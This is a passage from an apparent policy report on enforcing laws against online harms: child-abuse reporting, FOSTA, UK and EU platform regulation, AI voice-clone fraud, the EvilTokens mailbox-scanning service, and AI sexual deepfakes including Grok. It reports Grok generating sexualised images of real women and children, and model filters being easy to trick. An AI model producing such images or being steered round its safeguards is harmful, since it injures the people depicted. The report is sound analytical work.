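Grossman and colleagues interviewed 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors, defence lawyers and staff at platforms and NCMEC. They cite two estimates of the share of American reports that lead to an arrest, 5% and 7.6%. Both look high, since the task forces received about 909,000 reports in 2023 and make fewer than 13,000 arrests a year. Multiple reports about the same person could explain some of the gap, as Grossman and colleagues say that hundreds can involve a single offender.

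An offender's overall risk of arrest can be higher than the risk from any one report. If each report gave police a separate 5% chance of catching the offender, someone reported ten times would face a 40% chance of being caught. That might worry a habitual offender who knew about it, but a person who uploads one file faces much less risk.

A single detective can be responsible for 2,000 reports a year. The officers in the study could not prioritize the worst cases because they could not tell which those were. Of two reports that each described a person uploading one image, one might lead nowhere and the other to a child whom the uploader was abusing. In one case, a report about a single image led to five arrests, including that of a man who was selling his own son.

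Platforms make the sorting harder by leaving out details such as the time zone of an upload. They also report jokes and pictures that people shared in outrage, which can be illegal but rarely lead police to an abuser. In 2025, more than 10% of companies' reports still contained too little information for NCMEC to work out where the offence happened.

Court rulings further slow the handling of reports. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that NCMEC is a government entity or agent, and another held in 2021 that police need a warrant to open a reported file unless someone at the platform had already viewed it. Many reports come from automatic matches that no employee has viewed, so an officer may have to get a warrant to open a file that turns out to be a joke. NCMEC also avoids giving platforms written advice on what to report, in case defence lawyers argue that the platforms were working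 for the government.

By the time police reached a report, the platform had often deleted the account records, because the law required it to keep them for only 90 days. Congress extended the requirement to a year in 2024. Several of the study's recommendations took effect at least in part within 100 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Marking progress in the online child safety ecosystem*.

More detectives would help, but each would also need people to search homes, examine devices and interview witnesses. One officer estimated that a single report could take six months of work. Another told the researchers, "We aren't going to arrest our way out of the problem." Still, an officer in one state estimated that 3.8% of the state's reports in 2022 led police to rescue a child or contact one who was being blackmailed with sexual images.

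Attribution is often fairly easy in these cases because a good report includes the user's details and a possible location, but police lack time. Platforms can act on far more cases than police can, because removing a file and closing an account takes almost no work once software has found a match. Doing so reduces how often strangers look at pictures of a child's abuse, even though it does not punish anyone and a banned user can open another account.

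### The 2018 law on sex-trafficking advertisements

In 2018, Congress tried making websites legally responsible for one kind of user content. Craigslist had been the leading American site for commercial sex advertisements until 2010, when it closed its adult section under pressure from 17 state attorneys general. Buyers and sellers moved to Backpage. Three young women sued Backpage, saying that traffickers had advertised them there when they were underage, but in 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected the company. In January 2017, Senate investigators reported that Backpage had been editing advertisements to delete words that suggested a child, then publishing them.

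The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregards that the site is contributing to sex trafficking. The law also removed Section 230's protection against some trafficking lawsuits and state prosecutions. Supporters said it would give police tools to go after sites commonly used for commercial sex, according to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021).

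Prosecutors hardly used the new offence that FOSTA created. According to GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), between 2014 and 2020 the Justice Department brought at least 11 criminal cases against people who ran commercial sex websites, and only one used the new offence. The others relied mostly on racketeering and money-laundering laws, which officials said worked well enough. Federal authorities had seized Backpage five days before FOSTA became law. By March 2021 no court had awarded damages under the law's new civil provision, and a judge had dismissed the only claim.

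After FOSTA and the seizure of Backpage, many operators of advertising sites moved their servers and domain names abroad, mainly to Europe. No single site took Backpage's place. Buyers and sellers scattered across smaller advertising sites, social media, forums where buyers review prostitutes, and "sugar dating" sites that pair people for paid relationships. GAO found that these changes made tips and evidence harder to gather. It could not determine how much of the change came from FOSTA and how much from the seizure, because the two happened in the same week.

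Lawful services also shut down. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements in March 2018, days after Congress passed the bill, saying that "any tool or service can be misused" and that it could not risk the rest of its business. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* cites studies suggesting that the law probably put sex workers in more danger, because those who lost the sites where they advertised and shared information had to work on the street.

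Gretta Goodwin, the GAO official responsible for the report, told the magazine Filter that it might be premature to call the law of little use after only three years, according to *Federal Watchdog*. Supporters can add that the law may deter people from starting sites like Backpage, an effect that a count of prosecutions would miss. But the sites that moved to Europe suggest that many operators responded to the threat by relocating. FOSTA was most effective against companies like Craigslist, which had a lawful business to lose and stayed within reach of American courts.

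### Britain and the EU regulate the precautions

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 and the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 make platforms responsible for how they manage illegal content in general. Under the British law, a platform must assess how likely its users are to encounter illegal material, take proportionate steps to reduce the risk, and let people complain. Sites that carry pornography must check that users are adults. Ofcom, the communications regulator, publishes codes of practice, and a platform that follows them counts as complying.

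In the EU, every company that hosts users' content must provide a way to report illegal material and must explain its removals to the people affected. Platforms with more than 45 million EU users must also assess each year how their service could spread illegal content or harm basic rights. They must reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The EU kept its older rule that hosts are not liable for illegal posts they do not know about, and it still forbids governments to make platforms monitor everything users post.

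A regulator can impose an act-based sanction, penalising a platform for poor precautions without having to prove that a particular post caused harm. The European Commission's case against Meta over fraudulent advertising takes this approach. On 3 December 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, although users had seen them billions of times. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk stayed largely unchanged through four annual assessments. The Commission wants measures such as verifying advertisers' identities. Meta can still contest the finding.

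Regulators can also get platforms to change without fining them. Meta avoided a fine in November 2026 by promising to simplify its process for reporting illegal posts, which had taken up to 20 clicks, according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026). In Britain, X now reports to the regulator every quarter on how it handles suspected hate and terrorist content that users flag, according to Ofcom (2026).

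### Fines that nobody pays

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, €120 million against X, according to Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety*. The case concerned misleading verification badges, the site's advertising archive and researchers' access to data, so it did not test the rules on illegal content.

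Britain's maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of global revenue, whichever is greater, but its actual fines have been much smaller. In February 2026 Ofcom fined 8579 LLC, which runs adult websites, £1.35 million for failing to check ages. Antoniou, of the University of Essex, calls it the largest fine under that part of the Act at the time.

Ofcom has found it harder to collect fines than to impose them. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, reports 31 fines against 11 companies, totalling more than £7 million. Only two companies had paid, and their combined £135,000 was about 2% of the total. Most of the companies were small and based overseas, and some had organised themselves to avoid enforcement. Unlike most intermediaries, these companies have no address or money that Ofcom can reach.

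Ofcom can ask a court to cut off a site's income or block the site in Britain, but only while the site is still breaking the rules. An unpaid fine alone is not grounds for such an order, and Griffiths suggests that Parliament change this. He expects larger companies to pay their fines, since they usually have British assets that bailiffs could seize.

### Lawful speech and small forums

Civil-liberties groups argue that a company facing a fine of 10% of its revenue will remove lawful posts to be safe. Judging a platform by its systems weakens that incentive, because one missed post should not bring a penalty. But a cautious company may still expect the regulator to notice what it leaves up more than what it takes down. In July 2025 the Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee accused the EU of using its law to censor lawful speech, including Americans'. Defenders of the law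 reply that it makes no new kind of speech illegal and gives users a right to challenge removals. Nobody has a good measure of how much lawful speech platforms have removed because of the new laws. Platforms delete far more posts for breaking their own rules than for being illegal, and they might have deleted many of them without the new laws.

The British law also affects lawful material directly. Adults must prove their age, for example with an identity document or a face scan, to see legal pornography, and some do not trust websites with that information. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, challenged rules that it feared could force it to verify the identities of its volunteer editors. It lost in the High Court in August 2025, though the judge left room for a later challenge. Some small sites have decided the risk is too great for them. The volunteers who ran a British forum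 for hamster owners closed it in March 2025, as the duties on illegal content took effect.

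## Fraud with AI-generated voices, faces and messages

Governments can leave fraud to after-the-fact enforcement more easily than any other kind of AI misuse. Most fraudsters weigh risk against profit, and the money they take leaves a trail and can often be returned. Prosecutors can charge a thief who clones a voice under existing law, because deceiving people out of their money was already a crime. It is less certain that enforcement can keep up with the number of frauds or reach the people behind them, who often live far away.

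### A fake chief executive and a fake lawyer

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment accusing three men of using AI to take about $129 million from companies around the world. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), police arrested two of them in Spain, on 17 June and 5 August, and the third in the United Kingdom on 7 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The extradition requests were still pending when the department announced the case, and the charges have not been proven in court.

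The scheme allegedly ran from July 2024 to February 2026. According to the indictment, as described in ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), an employee would hear from someone posing as the company's chief executive and asking for help with a confidential deal. On calls, AI imitated the executive's voice or face. The caller then referred the employee to a second impostor, who posed as a lawyer at a large international firm, and the employee wired the money to an account the group controlled. Prosecutors say a Missouri hospital system lost about $4.8 million this way and a British financial technology company lost about $11.6 million.

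The group targeted thousands of companies, according to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*. The six losses that ABC News lists average $5.3 million, and if they are typical, only about two dozen companies paid. Edelson (2026) reports in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* that an employee of a New York investment firm authorised a $2.85 million transfer in October 2024, which the firm's operations department stopped at the last moment. A second check on large payments can work however good the imitation is, especially if someone calls the executive back on a number the company already has.

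The arrests show that police can reach suspects in other countries when the thefts are large enough. But the first arrest came almost two years after the scheme allegedly began. One of the three was convicted in 2008 of conspiracy to commit bank fraud, in the same federal court in Manhattan, and if the new charges are true, that conviction did not deter him.

### Freezing money before it moves on

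A bank transfer leaves a record of the receiving account, which investigators can use to recover the money as well as to find the thief. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) has a team that asks the receiving bank to freeze stolen money. If the money has already moved, the team tries the next bank. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 3,900 such cases in 2025, in which criminals tried to take $1.16 billion and banks froze $679 million, or 58%. Frozen money still has to be returned to its owner, so victims may have got back less.

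Freezing an account can also protect later victims. In March 2025 an elderly buyer in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account after getting an email that seemed to come from the company handling the sale. The team had the account frozen. Its owner was the victim of another scam, whom the criminals had told to send $1 million to Hong Kong. In April a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account and warned the city's bank, which recalled the payment.

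The 58% figure is a poor guide to fraud in general. The 3,900 cases involved an average of about $298,000, while the average loss across all complaints was $20,699. People reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. The frozen money was only about 3% of the 2025 losses.

Because banks can freeze money, criminals try to move it out of the banking system. In the $129 million case, the money went to accounts in the United States, Europe, the United Arab Emirates and China, and from there into cryptocurrency, according to Greig's *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (2026). More than half of the losses reported to IC3 in 2025 involved cryptocurrency. Many cryptocurrencies record every transfer publicly, so detectives can often follow the money, but if a thief holds it in his own digital wallet, no bank can freeze it. Tom's Hardware's *$21 billion stolen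 from more than 1 million Americans due to cybercrime* describes such money as difficult or impossible to recover.

Other fraudsters exploit victims' hope of recovering their money by posing as law firms or officials who can get it back for a fee. Some have impersonated IC3 staff. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that these recovery scams led to more than 10,500 complaints and an estimated $1.4 billion in losses in 2025.

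### Thefts too small to investigate

Suppose an investigation that crosses several borders costs $200,000. A police force can justify that to pursue someone who stole $5 million from one company, but not someone who stole $500 from one pensioner. A thief who steals $500 from each of 10,000 pensioners also takes $5 million, but his victims live in hundreds of places and each force sees only a case or two. His chance of being punished, p, may therefore be close to zero.

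Collecting complaints in one place helps with this. IC3 linked more than 600 American victims and $48.7 million in losses to a single criminal network in India, which encouraged India's Central Bureau of Investigation to raid the network's call centre in December 2025 and arrest six people. The FBI helped Indian police make about 175 arrests in 2025. Fake technical support and impersonation of government officials, the two frauds most associated with such call centres, produced more than 80,000 complaints that year. One arrest may account for many complaints, but most of the people making these calls evidently faced little risk of arrest.

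Punishment can also miss the people who run the fraud. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and criminal organisations in Southeast Asia carry out much of it. According to the FBI, these organisations force victims of human trafficking to write to the targets. The threat of an American prison sentence will not deter the trafficked people, because armed guards would punish them for stopping.

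AI makes the volume of fraud harder to police. The FBI says that investment fraudsters use it to quickly generate thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to its recipient. A fraudster who spends several hours on a conversation needs a large theft to make it worthwhile. If software can run the conversation for a few cents, he can profit from small thefts that no detective will investigate.

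It is uncertain how much fraud already depends on AI. In 2025, IC3 received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI (about 2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (about 4% of all losses). The true figures must be higher, since victims fooled by a cloned voice may never learn that it was cloned. The FBI counted only $30 million in AI-related losses from business email fraud, in which criminals pose as executives or suppliers to get a company to pay them. If the $129 million scheme took its money at a steady rate, it alone took about $80 million in 2025, although some of its victims were outside the United States.

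While voice cloning spread, losses from all business email fraud rose only slightly, from $2.95 billion in 2023 to $3.05 billion in 2025. Criminals were evidently already good at this fraud. Investment fraud losses nearly doubled over the same two years, from $4.6 billion to $8.6 billion. AI may have contributed, but it is impossible to tell from these figures how much.

### How a lawsuit shut down EvilTokens

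Police can act against many small frauds at once by going after the businesses that supply the fraudsters. EvilTokens was a criminal service that opened in February 2026 and sold its tools over the messaging app Telegram for $1,500 plus $500 a month. *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) describes how it worked. It tricked people into entering a code that gave a criminal access to their email without their revealing a password. AI then searched the mailbox for invoices and planned transfers, worked out who in the organisation could move money, and suggested whom to impersonate. It could also draft the messages. Criminals used to need days or weeks to study a mailbox, but EvilTokens did most of this in minutes.

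In September 2026 Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a nonprofit that helps health organisations with cybersecurity, sued in a US federal court. With the court's permission, Microsoft and dozens of other companies, including OpenAI, seized 50 websites and disabled 150 more web addresses. London's Metropolitan Police, to whom Microsoft had reported the service in August, arrested two men aged 32 and 38 on suspicion of money laundering and making articles for use in fraud. Both were out on bail later that month while the investigation continued.

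Unlike a prosecution, a civil lawsuit can close a criminal service before anyone knows who runs it, because a judge can order its web address taken away. Microsoft's own account, *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026), accordingly describes the operation as a disruption. The service had been open for about seven months before it was disrupted and was linked to more than 12,000 compromised mailboxes at over 10,000 organisations. It was the 40th service or network that Microsoft's crime unit had disrupted with a court's permission, which suggests that new ones keep replacing those that close.

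### Making banks repay the victims

Britain makes banks bear the cost of many frauds that the police will never solve. Since 7 October 2024, the sending bank has had to refund a customer, usually within five working days, if a fraudster tricked the customer into sending money to another British account. The limit is £85,000 per claim. The bank can deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent. It can do neither if the customer's vulnerability played a part. In the United States, banks generally owe nothing to customers who were tricked into authorising a payment.

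The bank that received the money pays half of the refund. Before the rule, it usually lost nothing when a fraudster used one of its accounts, so it had little financial reason to check carefully who opened them. The sending bank can question a customer who suddenly transfers his savings to a stranger, and British law now lets it hold a suspicious payment for a few days. Neither bank has to prove who committed the fraud before it acts.

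Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote the rule, found that banks returned 88% of the money lost in cases the rule covered during its first nine months. In 2023, when many banks followed a voluntary code, victims of this kind of fraud got back about two-thirds of their money.

It is less clear that the rule has reduced fraud. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counted 8% fewer cases of this kind in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but losses rose 12%, largely because of investment scams. Some fraud may also have shifted to payments the rule does not cover, such as transfers abroad or money that a customer first moves to his own cryptocurrency account. The rule also would not have helped the companies in the American indictment, because the only businesses it protects are very small ones.

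Banks object that they are paying for other companies' failures, since most of these frauds begin on social media or other websites, and many of the rest begin with a phone call or text message. They also warn that customers who expect a refund will take less care. The £100 deduction is probably too small to make customers much more careful, but being defrauded is unpleasant enough that few people will become careless on purpose. Honest customers also face delayed payments and, most likely, higher charges.

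Singapore extends responsibility to telephone companies. Under rules that took effect in December 2024, a bank pays for certain losses from fake websites and messages if it failed to take a specified precaution, such as sending alerts about transactions. If the bank took its precautions but a telephone company failed to block messages from unauthorised senders, the telephone company pays. If both met their obligations, the customer bears the loss. The rules give companies a reason to take the listed precautions, but less reason than the British rule does to invent better ones. They also exclude victims who were persuaded to make the payment themselves, like the employees in the $129 million case.

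### What an AI model can see

A government could instead require AI companies to stop their models from helping fraudsters, but a fraudulent message usually looks like an ordinary one. Executives' assistants write emails every day asking the accounts department to pay an invoice by Friday, and a criminal may ask a model for an email with the same wording. The fraud lies in who sends the email and whose account number it contains, and the model usually has no way to check either.

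Suppose people ask a company's model for 10 million emails about payments each month, and 2,000 of the requests come from fraudsters. A filter that caught half of the fraudulent requests and wrongly refused 1% of the others would stop 1,000 fraudulent emails and about 100,000 honest ones. Many of the blocked fraudsters could then reword the request, use another model or write the email themselves, as they did before AI. EvilTokens already used several companies' models. Fraudsters can also run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no company sees the requests.

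AI companies can learn more from an account's behaviour than from a single message. A finance manager might reasonably ask a model to find every unpaid invoice in her mailbox. A customer who asks this about thousands of mailboxes at unrelated organisations is much more suspicious, and closing that account would inconvenience few honest people. To spot this, however, the company has to keep and examine records of what its customers do, and a careful criminal can spread his requests over many accounts.

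Controls on voice cloning can be better targeted than controls on text, because most people with a lawful reason to copy a voice can get the speaker's permission. A service can ask the speaker to read out a sentence it has just chosen, which a fraudster with only a recording of a chief executive's speech cannot easily supply. Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four had no technical safeguard to ensure the speaker had agreed. A mandatory check of this kind would take each honest user perhaps a minute. It would not stop someone with freely downloadable voice-cloning software, who could even use it to produce the sentence that a stricter service asks for.

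## Sexual images made with AI

AI companies can filter requests to undress a woman in an uploaded photograph more accurately than requests for fraudulent messages, because the user's purpose is fairly plain, while an AI model usually cannot distinguish a fraudster's email from an honest one. However, after-the-fact enforcement can repair less of the damage than it can in fraud cases, because nobody can recall a picture that strangers have copied, whereas a bank can return stolen money.

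Faking a convincing nude photograph used to take skill and hours of work. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026) describes services that need only an ordinary portrait, give away the first few pictures to anyone with an email address, and are simple enough for children to use. In 2023, schoolchildren in the Spanish town of Almendralejo passed around fake nudes of local girls, and a juvenile court later put 15 of them on probation for a year. Offenders like these are hard to deter, because a 14-year-old who thinks the picture is a joke isn't weighing the risk of going to court. Other offenders are strangers, who may live abroad and be hard to identify.

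### Pictures that outlast the websites

Removing a picture from one website does not remove copies elsewhere. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including about one in six of the women, to sexual deepfakes. It found manipulated pictures still online for eight members, all women. Many of the others appeared on pages that advertised an AI tool beside a politician's portrait, or in search listings for material that may never have existed. The one-in-six figure therefore overstates how many of the women have fake pictures online. For 26 members, the search engine still listed pages from websites that were already offline.

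AI-made images of child sexual abuse also get past the software platforms use to detect known abuse images, because each one is new. The Internet Watch Foundation found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Detectives may now spend days looking for a child who does not exist, or dismiss a picture of a real child as AI-made.

### Two weeks of Grok

In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI gave all users of his social network X tools to create and edit images with its chatbot, Grok, according to a lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Users could reply to someone's photograph with a request, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Many asked for women in bikinis or sexual poses, and some asked for the same with children. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* points out that victims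 did not need to have taken an intimate picture, since ordinary photos posted online were enough.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. It examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted and scaled up the results. The figure for children is based on about 100 images in the sample, so with sampling error alone, the true number could be between roughly 18,000 and 28,000. *The New York Times*, counting more conservatively, estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

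The group counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, and it did not check whether an image altered a real photograph or showed an invented person. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls all 23,000 images child sexual abuse material, but some probably do not meet the legal definition. Even if only a tenth of the 3 million images showed a real person without their consent, that would be 300,000 in less than two weeks.

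On 9 January 2026 X limited the feature to paying customers. On 14 January it said it would stop all users from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes. At the estimated average rate, each day of delay allowed about 270,000 more sexualised images. In the following weeks, Reuters reporters found that Grok still produced sexualised pictures in most of their tests, even when they told it that the person objected.

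### Blaming the user or the company

X first responded by threatening anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content with the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Police have since arrested several people for making child abuse images with Grok, in some cases because X reported them, as Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn recount on the technology blog Techdirt. In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man on similar grounds. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that the company was also facing lawsuits that blamed xAI itself.

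Requests are fairly easy to trace here because X knows which account made each one, but their volume is a problem for police. The American task forces that investigate online crimes against children make about 12,600 arrests a year for all such offences, while Grok may have produced 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days. These numbers are not directly comparable, because one user can make hundreds of images and many users live outside the United States. Still, police could not have kept up with Grok, whereas the company could restrict it with a single decision.

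Governments therefore acted against the company. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a few weeks in January. Britain's Ofcom opened an investigation. French police searched X's Paris office in February. The European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act in January and had not decided it by early December.

Vergnolle found that none of X's three yearly risk assessments under that law mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. She asks whether Europe needs new AI rules or should first enforce the ones it has. That is a fair question about X, but Shultz and colleagues point out that the law's strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms, while most of these pictures are on small sites, often based offshore.

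In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on 23 November 2026 under their consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. The AI company, now called SpaceXSI, replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that those people should be prosecuted. The states' lawsuits are also after-the-fact enforcement, but against companies that can pay and can change the product. American courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects the companies less than it protected AOL, but it may, because it covers what other people post and the AI company's own software made the images.

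### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, a US federal law signed on 19 May 2025, has two parts. The first makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether the image is real or synthetic. It took effect immediately, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime. The act does not criminalize making an image and keeping it, although other laws cover sexual images of children.

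In 2026 an Ohio man who had harassed women with AI-made sexual images pleaded guilty to several offences, including the new one. This appears to have been the first conviction under the Act. The police are well placed to handle a case like this because the offender knew his victims and they could help identify him.

The second part has applied to platforms since 19 May 2026. A website or app that carries users' content must give victims a way to request removal, and must take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) enforces this part and has opened a website where victims can report platforms that do not comply. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your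 intimate images* (2026) advises victims to report a platform that has neither removed the image nor replied within 48 hours.

The FTC began by warning 12 "nudify" websites, which offer to make people in photographs appear naked, to comply immediately, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026). The FTC wrote that the letter was not a formal finding of a violation. The Act is poorly suited to these sites because it regulates places where users post pictures, and a site that gives the picture only to the customer who ordered it may have nothing to take down.

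Civil-liberties groups object that people can abuse the power to demand a picture's removal. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the Take It Down Act for himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online. Unlike the copyright system, the Act gives the person who posted a picture no procedure for getting it restored, and it protects a platform from liability if it removes a lawful picture in good faith. If a platform risked $53,088 for each valid request it ignored and lost $1 for each lawful picture it removed, it would save money by obeying any request with more than about a 0.002% chance of being valid.

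The FTC is unlikely to fine a platform for every honest mistake, and a moderator can easily see that an unflattering photograph of a politician is not an intimate image. Nude images that the person agreed to publish, such as an adult performer's work, are harder to judge, because a stranger could pose as the performer and the platform has two days to check who sent the request. It is too early to say how common false requests are, but experience with copyright requests suggests that platforms should expect some. For a victim, though, two days can be too long, since other people may save the picture within minutes.

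### Filters and cleaner training data

A company that runs an image model on its own computers can train the model to refuse certain requests, screen what users type, and check each picture before showing it. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a month, 50,000 of which seek to undress a real person. A filter that caught 90% of these and wrongly refused 0.1% of the rest would stop 45,000 abusive pictures and about 100,000 harmless ones. That is roughly two wrong refusals for each correct one, compared with 100 for the fraud filter in the previous section. An art student or a swimwear shop would sometimes have to reword a request, but that inconvenience is small compared with the harm of an abusive picture that nobody can withdraw.

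Filters don't reliably stop people who try to get around them. OpenAI and Google block requests for nude pictures of real people, but Koever cites researchers who found in October 2026 that the companies' new models were easy to trick. Even an unreliable filter probably stops many schoolchildren, who may give up after the first refusal.

It does nothing about models that people run themselves. The research group AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image tools on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Seven would undress a woman in response to a plain request. Only 3% had any moderation, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

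Developers can also remove sexual pictures from a model's training data. A model trained on few pictures of naked bodies draws them badly, and users cannot switch this safeguard off as they could a filter. Removal also keeps real abuse images out of training. In 2023, Stanford researchers confirmed more than 1,000 such images in LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of image links that developers had used to train popular models.

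Removing nudity from training data is only a partial protection for open-weight models, because others can train them further on the kind of images the developer removed. Earlier versions also stay in circulation. When the British company Stability AI released a version of its open model Stable Diffusion in 2022 with most of the nudity removed from its training data, many users kept the previous one. Illustrators and medical artists are also worse off when the filtering leaves a model bad at drawing bodies.

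### Bans on nudify tools

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) forbids companies to offer AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. A general-purpose system is banned only if it lacks adequate safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result of using it without significant technical changes. Companies can meet the safeguard requirement with measures such as cleaned training data, filters and checks for abuse. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

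The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. National governments added it to their negotiating position in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The ban took effect on 2 December, about 11 months after the Grok episode, which was fast for EU legislation but too late to affect the episode.

On the day the EU's ban on AI nudifiers took effect, nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites were still open to users in Germany and Italy. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that the ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. His team tested them with an AI-generated picture of a nonexistent person. None of the sites refused the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. The test does not prove that the sites would break the law with a real photograph,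 but their main safeguard seemed to be asking users to confirm that they had consent. The regulation requires a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent, which a tick box is very unlikely to provide.

The only nudification site that appeared to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the EU's ban, but sites outside Europe may ignore fines, as many small pornography sites have ignored Ofcom's.

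Governments can still reach the businesses that these sites depend on. Mantzarlis found that the sites relied on mainstream companies such as Google and the internet services firm Cloudflare. The European Commission has asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they do to stop nudify apps from spreading, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, had found 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, and the companies then removed many of them. Removing the apps takes away the easiest way for a teenager to make these images on his phone, but he can still open a nudify website in his browser.

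Britain has gone further against users by making it a crime, since February 2026, to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody publishes it. The government announced in December 2025 that it would also outlaw supplying nudify tools. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, Alexandersson (2026) interprets the EU's new ban as covering private individuals. That is doubtful because the AI Act's definition of a user, or "deployer", excludes personal, non-professional activity. National criminal law will probably have to deal with ordinary users.

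American bans face a constitutional obstacle. Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it, arguing that it violates free speech. Techdirt's founder, Mike Masnick, despises the apps but thinks the law is far too broad. He contrasts it with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images. The state's supreme court upheld that law in 2020 because it covered only intentional sharing without consent and made exceptions for journalism, medicine and science, among others.

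### One purpose or many

A tool built only to undress people in photos is easier to ban because hardly anyone loses a lawful use of it. The same was true of gun kits and of the phones that EncroChat sold to criminals. The seller's advertising also shows what the tool is for, so a regulator does not have to measure how often it produces forbidden pictures. Sellers can call the product a photo editor instead, but then they have to attract customers without saying what it does.

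Banning a general image model would take it away from millions of designers, teachers and hobbyists to stop a small share of requests. Regulators therefore have to judge its safeguards, and a filter can stop being adequate as soon as someone publishes a way around it. Grok has many ordinary uses, but if the states can prove that its makers designed and advertised a mode for producing nudity, the defence that users misused a neutral tool will be much weaker.

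Open-weight models make the distinction even harder to draw, because anyone can turn a general model into a tool for undressing people in photos. At least two of the ten sites appeared to use Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Koever reports that under the EU rules, a person who deliberately modifies an open model for this purpose, for instance by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the result. AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, had warned that making the original developers liable for every misuse would hold back research and leave the market to a few large companies. Alexandersson thinks it is unclear whether the ban covers someone who only distributes a model's weights.

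Closing the websites would help even if the models stay available. Running an image model at home takes a fairly powerful computer and some patience, and many people who now use a free website would probably not bother. Those who did would leave no record with any company, and the police might learn of the pictures only after someone shared them.

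## Computer break-ins carried out with AI

Police may never learn of a computer break-in, whereas they usually hear about a fake nude picture once someone shares it. A thief who copies a hospital's patient records leaves the originals in place, so the hospital may not notice for months. If it does notice, it may not report the theft, to protect its reputation.

Breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries, even if the intruder takes nothing. The United States has had a federal law against it since the 1980s and Britain since 1990, and both laws apply whether the intruder uses AI or types every command himself. AI therefore created little need for new criminal laws, and even before AI the main difficulty was catching the intruder.

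### How rarely police caught hackers before AI

Hackers often rent servers under false names and send their attacks through other people's computers in several countries. To trace them, detectives have to ask for records in each country, and a company may have deleted its records by the time a foreign request arrives. Governments identify the culprits in many large cases, but they can arrest only those who live in or travel to a country that will hand them over.

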